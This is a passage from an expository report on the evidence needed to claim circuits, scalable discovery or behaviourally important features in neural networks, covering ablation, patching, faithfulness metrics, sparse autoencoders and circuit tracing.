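# What evidence should be required before claiming a causal circuit, scalable discovery or a behaviourally important feature in a neural network

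## What the three claims assert

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that a trained neural network uses to turn an input into an output. Most of the work concerns language models, which continue a text by predicting its next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers choose the training data and procedure, but training sets the network's weights and leaves no explanation of what each one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, propose what each part does, and then check the proposal. The paper adds that researchers have commonly mistaken proposals for conclusions.

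Interpretability papers often claim that a circuit exists in a model, that a method for finding circuits scales, or that an internal feature matters for behaviour. These claims need different evidence, and loose vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers, which makes their results hard to compare.

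### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token position, as it stands after each layer, is the residual stream. Every layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ computes

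h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the residual stream after the attention heads have added their part. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Rome". The gap between the two is the logit difference, a common yardstick in this research. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can ask how much of that gap came from one particular head or MLP.

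A circuit is a set of such parts, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. After the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. A head in a later layer matches the second B to that information and raises the logit of C. Barez and colleagues recount that these two kinds of head suffice for the behaviour in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

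### Features and dictionaries

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with directions in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on a given input. A feature is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as a direction along which the activations shift whenever the text is about Paris. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling something a feature only if it both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" for the entries of a learned dictionary, because "feature" has several meanings. This report uses the first, looser definition, under which a feature's effect on behaviour is unknown until someone tests it.

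Most features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction and b is a constant. Training penalises both the difference between ĥ and h and the use of many coefficients. On a sentence about France, an SAE with 16,000 features might rebuild the activation from a few dozen, including one that fires (has a coefficient above zero) on French place names.

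A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and imitates that layer's output. If an MLP helps to turn "capital" and "France" into "Paris", its transcoder should produce roughly the same result using only a few features. Replacing parts of the trained network (the original model) with transcoders or SAEs gives a replacement model, which is easier to read but doesn't compute exactly the same thing, and the difference can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting a dictionary with 16 million entries into GPT-4 worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

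Many dictionaries also have a gate, a rule that sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold or ranks among the largest. This report uses "gate" only in that sense. Other writers use it for a condition that a result must pass, as *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) does. This report calls such a condition a "criterion".

### Ways of testing a part

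Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input. For example, a researcher might zero one attention head while the model processes "The capital of France is" and check whether "Paris" still scores higher than "Rome". Patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher could save a head's output on "The capital of Italy is", insert it during the France prompt, and check whether the score for "Rome" rises relative to "Paris". Sharkey and colleagues note that patching in this example picks out the parts behind the difference between the two answers but misses whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

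Steering increases a feature's activation while the model generates text, to push the text towards a concept. When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, strengthened a "hair" feature, the model continued "She saw" with text about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Attribution estimates a part's contribution without intervening on each part in turn. One common version takes the gradient of the logit difference with respect to a connection (how fast the difference would change if the signal on that connection changed slightly) and multiplies it by how much that signal differs between the France and Italy prompts. The product estimates the effect of patching the connection. Barez and colleagues point out that this method scores every connection at once with two forward runs of the model and one backward run, whereas patching takes a separate run for each connection.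 But the estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, so it can be poor where the response is nonlinear.

### The claims

To claim a circuit is to say that named parts of the original model produce a stated behaviour on a stated set of inputs. The inputs must be stated because some methods trace a single prompt and others average over a dataset. A diagram of how a model completed one sentence about France is weak evidence about how it handles capitals in general. The parts must also be in the original model, but those shown in a diagram may belong to a replacement model.

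The word "produce" makes the claim causal. It implies both that a part is causally relevant and that it does a particular job, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat as separate claims in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. For example, ablating either of two heads may spoil the answer, even though one finds the country and the other retrieves the city. A list of heads that matter is therefore a weaker result than an account of how they work together. A circuit may also produce only part of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, so a circuit claim should include a figure for faithfulness, the amount of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left intact.

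To claim that a method scales is to claim that it stays accurate and practical to run as models, behaviours or feature counts grow. Both its accuracy and the resources it uses have to be measured. Attribution takes little enough compute to run on large models, but that doesn't show that its scores are still right there. Scaling in one respect also doesn't show that a method scales in another. Most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour over many tokens remains hard to analyse. A method could therefore run on a model ten times the size and still fail on a longer piece of behaviour.

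Feature counts are especially easy to misread. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares dictionaries of 16,384 and 1,048,576 entries for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The larger dictionary was 64 times as wide and had 15.6 times as many features that ever fired, but only 4.35 times as many whose alteration changed the model's behaviour. The share of firing features that affected behaviour therefore fell by more than two-thirds. Because counting firing features suggests much faster progress than counting those that affect behaviour, anyone claiming that discovery scales has to say which they counted.

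An importance claim is a claim that changing a feature changes what the model does, by a stated amount and under stated conditions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows why both details matter. It tested SAE features that each fire mainly on one name, using sentences in which a model must name the person who receives something. Ablating a feature cut the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its own name was the right answer and had essentially no effect otherwise. With fifteen such features ablated together, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. It is therefore fair to say that a feature contributes to the prediction of its name, but it would be false to say that the model needs the feature for these prompts.

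The type of intervention is one of the conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, distinguishes what ablation can show from what addition can show. If ablating a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the conditions of the test, but another feature might compensate on other inputs. If adding the feature's direction induces the behaviour, the direction can be sufficient in that context, but the addition may bypass the steps the model normally uses to activate the feature. The prompt is another condition, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the prompt's wording and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

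### One feature, three open questions

Suppose a researcher browsing an SAE's dictionary by hand finds feature 9508 in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, an example from Arad and colleagues. They labelled the feature by projecting its direction straight onto the vocabulary and taking the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The top five were all spellings of "primary". Of the tokens on which the feature fired most strongly, 82% were on that list, so the feature reliably detects the word.

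To measure the feature's effect, the researchers gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplified the feature strongly, and scored how far the best-placed token on the list rose, combining its probability with its rank. The feature scored 0.000005, compared with 0.808 for the "hair" feature, which scored zero as a detector of its own tokens. Few of the 6,800 features they sampled from two sizes of Gemma 2 scored high on both measures.

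The researcher with feature 9508 could now publish a description of when it fires. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats such a description as a separate claim with its own tests, which check whether the label predicts when the feature fires on unseen examples, including near misses. A claim that the feature is important would have no support, and neither would a circuit claim, since nobody has traced what feeds the feature or what depends on it. A claim of scalable discovery would also lack support, because finding one feature by hand doesn't show how accurate a method would be at scale or what resources it would need.

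The researcher could not conclude that the feature is irrelevant. The effect score measures only how steering after one neutral opening affects the tokens on the feature's own list. Ablating the feature in a sentence that contains "primary" might produce a different result. At a very high steering strength, the model did repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

By contrast, the ablations of the name features in *From Correlation to Cause* support a modest claim of importance, limited to a specified size of effect and range of prompts. Identifying the circuit around those features and showing that the search scales would each need separate work.

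### Fixing the criterion before the result

A go/no-go criterion is a condition that researchers set before they know the result, and they make the claim only if the result meets it. For a claim that a feature is behaviourally important, the criterion might be that ablating the feature lowers the logit difference on new prompts by at least 0.5, and by at least three times as much as an ablation of equal size in a random direction.

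The order matters because researchers can choose the layer, the prompts, the measure of success and the cut-off, and if they choose after seeing the data, some combination will usually look convincing. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) had 36 candidate effects to examine. If none were real and each faced the usual 5% test, nearly two would still pass by chance on average. The study therefore fixed its candidates, controls, layer-selection rule and correction for multiple tests before anyone examined the formal causal data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) likewise set its thresholds, random seeds and sample size for a fourth model before using the test data. Preregistration, which means filing such rules publicly or in an archive, lets others check that the rules came first.

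A criterion can fail by admitting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) reports an example of the first, in which a faulty analysis pipeline produced spurious statistical significance. The remedy was to require that control runs, which should show no effect, show none before anyone reads the main result. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example of the second, from a model of unusual design. The model had spread the distinction between grammatical words and content words over many units, so ablating a single unit that made this distinction changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of prediction error). Removing the whole direction from the layer's output did 148 times the damage of removing a random direction of equal size. A criterion that required an effect from single-unit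 ablation would have rejected a distinction the model relied on.

Applying a stricter threshold to the same evidence leads to fewer false claims but more true claims withheld. Better tests can reduce both errors, as the switch from units to directions did. Failing a criterion need not count as evidence of absence. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* has a separate verdict, "Undetermined", for when the evidence is incomplete or the leading explanation is too close to its rivals.

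The evidence required depends on how the claim will be used. An attribution score or a few ablations may be enough for a researcher choosing which features to study next, because a false lead wastes a few days and demanding too much evidence too early could miss a discovery. A developer who wants to cite a circuit as a reason to believe that a model will not deceive its users needs much stronger evidence, gathered on inputs that resemble those the model will receive in deployment. A false claim in this case could lead to the deployment of an unsafe system, while withholding the claim would lead to delay and further testing.

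## Ablation and patching tests on the original model

The basic evidence for a circuit comes from ablating or patching parts of the original model, either everything outside the proposed circuit or the circuit itself. The results of both tests depend on the kind of ablation, the prompts and the comparison.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the full model's average score on a set of prompts, F(C) its score when researchers leave only the circuit C intact, and F(∅) its score when they ablate every part under study. Then

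faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

If the full model's logit difference is 3.0, the circuit's is 2.6 and the ablated baseline is 0, faithfulness is 2.6/3.0, or 0.87. Subtracting the baseline matters when the ablated model scores above zero. If it guesses on a two-choice question, it is right half the time, so a circuit with 90% accuracy in a model with 100% has a faithfulness of (90 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.8, rather than 0.9. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the circuit omits components that make that answer less likely.

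High faithfulness doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either one is enough. A circuit with only one of them scores 3.0 out of 3.0, although the other route is also at work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore added a criterion of completeness. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of its parts,

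|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small, where "∖K" means that the researcher removes the parts in K as well. If K is the whole of the known route, the circuit falls to 0 while the model, which still has its other route, stays at 3.0. The gap reveals that something is missing.

Minimality is the requirement that every part of the circuit does some work. A circuit is minimal if, for every part v, there is some set K of its other parts for which

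|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))|

is large. The definition includes K because of redundancy. In a circuit that contains both routes, removing one part changes nothing as long as the other route works. If the researcher removes the other route first, the same part becomes indispensable.

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, because the researcher keeps only the circuit. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher removes only the circuit. A circuit can pass either test and fail the other. In the two-route model, each route is sufficient, so neither is necessary. An early MLP that every later part depends on may be necessary, but it can't produce the answer by itself.

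Researchers can also test sufficiency by running the model on a prompt with a different answer and patching in the circuit's activations from the original prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this isolates the circuit less well, because the original prompt's signal can travel from the circuit through connections outside it.

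### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed their criteria on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They studied sentences that introduce two people and then mention one of them again. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the text stops at "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of cases.

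The group proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition Heads ("S" is the subject, John) steer later attention away from it, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name into the output.

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the logits, replacing the signal a head sent to particular later parts of the model with the signal it sent when given a sentence containing three unrelated names. They also tested whether the heads did what they were thought to do. When they simulated a Name Mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

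For the faithfulness test, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, which removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the full score, with no baseline subtracted. The circuit also passed their minimality test, although some parts contributed very little. For each part, they found a set of other circuit parts such that, once that set was removed, removing the part as well changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's.

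In the necessity test, the researchers removed all three Name Movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over their function, though some had behaved quite differently before the ablation. The researchers called these Backup Name Mover Heads and suspected that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network. Someone who had run only this ablation could have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

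The backup heads also show why a circuit should be tested for completeness as well as faithfulness. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads and without the heads that make the right name less likely. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it did much worse than the model once they removed a whole class of heads from both. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both. But when they searched for the worst subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score. They could not test all of the roughly 67 million subsets of 26 heads, but the ones they found were enough to show that the circuit was incomplete.

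The researchers also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. Adding one made the model prefer "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. In a control passage with an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

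All of these tests left the MLPs in place. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are sufficient only when the MLPs are present.

### How the method changes the score

Miller and colleagues examined how much such scores depend on seemingly minor choices. Researchers must decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, and which values to substitute at which token positions. They must also decide whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The seven earlier studies in the comparison each used a different combination.

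On the indirect-object circuit, ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating heads. Substituting activations from another sentence gave lower scores than substituting averages, though for connections the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the most natural test is to ablate connections at those positions. The median score under that test was well over 100%.

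The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.5, or 70%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

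The example also shows how a circuit can look faithful on average without reproducing the model's behaviour on many individual prompts, because it overshoots on some and falls short on others. In the real data, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

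Tests on a tiny transformer suggest that no single kind of ablation is always correct. Engineers had compiled a program directly into its weights, so there was no doubt that it computed what share of the tokens so far were the letter x. One of its connections carried only the position of each token. Setting that connection to zero breaks the computation, which implies that it belongs to the circuit. But patching in its value from another sentence changes nothing, because token positions are the same in every sentence, so a patching test would exclude it.

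Three automatic search methods had appeared to fail on this model because the target circuit was based on zero ablation, while the methods used patched values or an approximation to them. When Miller and colleagues made the ablations match, all three methods recovered the target circuit perfectly.

The substituted value is therefore part of the claim. Setting heads to zero also tests whatever makes the model predict that a name should come next, while substituting an average over sentences about people keeps that information and tests only the choice between names. Both methods are legitimate, but readers can't tell which of these a score measures unless they know the ablation method.

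### Statistical tests on six circuits

A faithfulness of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits of similar size would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two were compiled programs like the one above. The other four came from trained models and were for identifying indirect objects, continuing repeated sequences (induction), predicting the next variable name in a Python docstring, and a "greater-than" task, in which the model must predict a later end year for a war that began in 1673.

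Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- **Independence.** After the researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's score should carry no information about the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should do more damage than removing a connection that the researchers had added to the circuit at random.

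The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

These failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model scores higher but ignores the margin, so a circuit that always falls slightly short of the model fails as badly as one that falls far short. The minimality test removes connections from an otherwise intact circuit, so a connection that serves a backup head can look useless. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also limited evidence, because it means only that the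 test did not detect a discrepancy, which is more likely with a small or noisy sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real discrepancy.

The more flexible tests compare a circuit with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two were more faithful than those containing 30%. So the published circuits are far from arbitrary, even though most fail the strict tests.

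In the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, patching the entire model with activations from altered prompts did less damage than patching only the circuit. This anomaly disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead. Patching only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, so some of the damage may come from the mixture rather than the loss of the circuit. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence by itself and worth checking with a second kind of ablation.

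*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) lists recent studies of whether a circuit survives a change of dataset, estimator or training run. It also lists findings that several different circuits can be equally faithful to one behaviour. Newer circuit studies have also adopted stronger controls.

### Testing what a part computes

Ablation shows that a part matters but reveals little about what information it carries. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that tests both. The researcher writes a simple program, matches each step to a part of the model, and then swaps activations in every way that should not change the model's behaviour if the match is right.

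Take a network that receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Suppose the hypothesis is that part A records whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two results, and part C plays no role. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher should be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input at all. The full procedure makes many such swaps at once:

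1. Choose an input at random and start from the model's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the output under the hypothesis, draw another input that gives the corresponding step of the program the same value.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis leaves out, take activations from a random input.
4. Repeat this for the parts further upstream until every route reaches the input, then compute the output from the assembled activations.
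5. Average the score over many runs and compare it with the model's usual score.

Suppose A actually passed on the exact number and a later part used it. An ablation would correctly show that A matters, and a circuit containing A could be perfectly faithful. But scrubbing would replace a 5 with an 8 and the output would change, so the researcher would learn that the description of A was wrong.

Redwood Research acknowledge that the method can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. It checks whether a part of the model treats the right inputs as equivalent, but not how that part represents the difference between them. Uninformative hypotheses can also pass easily. If someone proposes that every part matters and depends on every detail of the input, the test allows hardly any swaps, so the hypothesis passes. Miller and colleagues also note that the number of routes through a transformer grows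 exponentially with its number of layers, which often makes tests of this kind impractical.

An interchange intervention tests for a specific change in the output instead. The researcher chooses a variable in the proposed program, such as the position of the repeated name, and a part of the model that is supposed to hold it. They then:

1. take a base prompt, in which John is repeated and the answer is "Mary", and a source prompt, in which Mary is repeated;
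2. work out what the program would answer on the base prompt if the variable had its value from the source prompt (here the program would discard Mary and answer "John");
3. run the model on the source prompt and save the activation of the chosen part;
4. insert that activation into the run on the base prompt and check whether the model answers "John".

The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. This test is more demanding than ablation because many changes can break a computation, but far fewer can redirect it to a particular answer.

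Senthil Kumar ran a test of this kind on the S-Inhibition Heads. In unmodified GPT-2 Small, the swap produced the predicted answer in 64.5% of pairs, compared with 3% for a random set of heads of the same size. The heads therefore carry much of what Wang and colleagues attributed to them, but the prediction based on their published account was wrong for about a third of the pairs.

Geiger (2025) treats patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis as cases of a single theory, causal abstraction, which concerns when a simple causal model fairly describes a more complicated one. For all of these tests, researchers have to choose which hypotheses to test, and if they choose the wrong ones they may miss real structure, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges.

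### When patching works through an unused direction

Many researchers try to be more precise by patching only a single direction, or a small set of directions (a subspace), within a part's activation, since one head or layer may carry several kinds of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output exactly as expected without affecting the mechanism the model normally uses.

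A network with three hidden units illustrates this. It receives a number x and should return x. The first and third units equal x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it. Changing the second unit would change the output, but while that unit stays at 0, the output comes entirely from the third.

On a base input of −1, the units are (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. On a source input of 1, they are (1, 0, 1). We then patch the direction that points equally along the first and second units. The source has a larger value along this direction, and adding the difference to the base run gives (0, 1, −1). The output is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for an input of 1.

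The unit that carries x hasn't changed, even though the patch appears to succeed completely. The patch used variation in the first unit to change the second, which the network never otherwise uses, and this changed the output. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway. Patching either unit alone would have exposed the problem because the output wouldn't have changed. Nothing later in the network uses the first unit, and the second is 0 on both inputs. The patch also set the second unit to a value it never takes in ordinary use.

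Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a search for illusions may reject sound explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated subspaces, but still credit the examples with advancing the field.

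The arithmetic above shows that the problem can occur. It is harder to say how often it occurs in trained language models, and the dispute is largely about that and about what should count as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence, but they don't reject it. Splitting the direction into the part that varies and the part that later layers read is a fairly easy first step.

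### Matched controls in the animacy circuits

A matched control is an intervention of the same size on parts that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis. Random connections are the usual choice, but most connections in a large model have little to do with any one task, so a circuit can easily outperform them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used a harder comparison.

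They studied how four models choose between a living and a non-living continuation. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while something like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". The score was the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They used a gradient-based estimate to rank the models' connections on 500 sentence pairs, then tested the ranking on several thousand others.

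The smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 were large, containing 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Yet removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model destroyed the behaviour.

To check whether any 20 important connections would have done the same, the researchers removed those ranked 21 to 40, then 41 to 60, and so on down to 200. They also removed 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. The table gives the remaining faithfulness and, for the controls, includes only the most damaging set.

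| Model | Top 20 removed | Worst band of 20 | Worst random set of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The gap is large in every model. Because the controls were also high-ranking connections, this gap is much better evidence of necessity than a comparison with connections from anywhere in the network.

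Punzo and colleagues also looked for backups, which had complicated the indirect-object study. They deleted the whole circuit, repeated the search on what was left, and found nothing with a faithfulness above 0.0005. They caution that a backup might still exist but require a different search objective or a much larger set of connections. A simpler explanation may be that one of the most important connections runs from the input into the first MLP, and cutting it could deprive every later route of information about the verb. The top 20 would then be necessary without being specific to animacy. Measuring how much the same removal harms unrelated tasks would help to distinguish these explanations.

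### Testing every subset of a small circuit

Completeness and minimality involve every subset of a circuit, and most circuits have too many subsets to test them all. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, and one with 400 has 2^400. Senthil Kumar responded by training the model so that its circuits become smaller.

His method removes the lowest-ranked connections, then trains a small set of additional weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. It keeps each cut only if task accuracy and general language performance stay within set limits. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the strongest method that left the weights unchanged.

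Nineteen circuits were small enough to test exhaustively, with 5,952 subsets in total. Eleven had no smaller subset that kept accuracy within the limit. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary connections, and the eighth had 12 connections where 3 were enough. Comparable circuits in the untrained models all had at least 68 connections, too many to check this way.

Removing the entire circuit also reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random connections. On the indirect-object task, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.52, about chance, while random removal left it at 0.98. The difference was less clear for subject–verb agreement. Accuracy there fell from 0.74 to 0.22, but random removal also lowered it to 0.62, so without this control the whole drop would have been attributed to the circuit.

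Senthil Kumar uses "minimal" more narrowly than Wang and colleagues did, counting a circuit as minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Backups are unnecessary by that standard, and the condensed indirect-object circuit did drop three of the eight Backup Name Movers. Wang and colleagues' definition includes the backups because they become essential once the main heads are removed. Researchers who claim that a circuit is minimal should therefore state whether it is meant to include redundant parts.

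Another limitation is that the exhaustive tests were run on the retrained copy, not the original model. The condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, but matching answers don't guarantee the same computation. In the interchange test on the S-Inhibition Heads, the condensed circuit followed the published algorithm in 93% of pairs, compared with 64.5% for the original model. A circuit with the original weights and matching accuracy reached 73.5%, so isolating a circuit may account for some of the difference. The training probably also made the model follow the algorithm more closely. A claim about the original model would therefore require repeating the important tests on it.

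### The scope of a passed test

Every result in this section holds for a particular set of inputs, and a circuit that works on those inputs can fail on others. When Punzo and colleagues tested their animacy circuits on different sentences, or asked for named people and things instead of common nouns, the circuits mostly continued to work, although Qwen's accuracy fell to 33% on the new sentences. When they made both changes at once, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 5% to 52% while the full models still scored between 84% and 94%, so the circuits no longer explained how the models did the task.

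The original tests also excluded every pair of sentences on which a model had failed, about half of all pairs, so they provide no evidence about the causes of those failures.

Passing a test shows that a specific intervention had a specific effect on specific inputs. For the indirect-object circuit, the faithfulness result supports roughly the claim that 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on sentences built from 15 templates. This applies when the MLPs are intact and every other head's output is replaced with its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

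## Circuits found in a replacement model

Many recent circuits are made of features rather than attention heads and MLPs. Researchers find these circuits by studying a replacement model, so they then have to show that the original model works the same way. The best-known method is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025.

### How circuit tracing builds a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features there are

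a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ),

where W_ℓ is the encoder and JumpReLU is a gate with a learned threshold. The imitated MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ,

where D_(k→ℓ) is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and one cross-layer feature can represent the whole series, which makes the resulting diagram much shorter. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

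To explain an output, the researchers run the original model on one prompt and save its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and normalisation factors (the amounts by which it rescales its activations). They hold both fixed in the replacement model. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, they add the difference back as a constant, shown in the diagram as an error node.

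With these parts fixed, features affect one another linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) is the strength of all the direct routes between them. If a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say D" feature, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. If everything else contributes 0.5, the input is 1.7, and "say D" fires if its threshold is lower than that.

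The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, typically removing 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They also group similar features by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, in which features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for outputting that word's first letter in the right position, and these promote "DAG".

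Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. When a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but it omits the key step, that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Error nodes can hide just as much. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

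### Why the match on one prompt is guaranteed

On the chosen prompt, the error nodes make the replacement model reproduce every activation and logit of the original exactly, even if the transcoder is poor.

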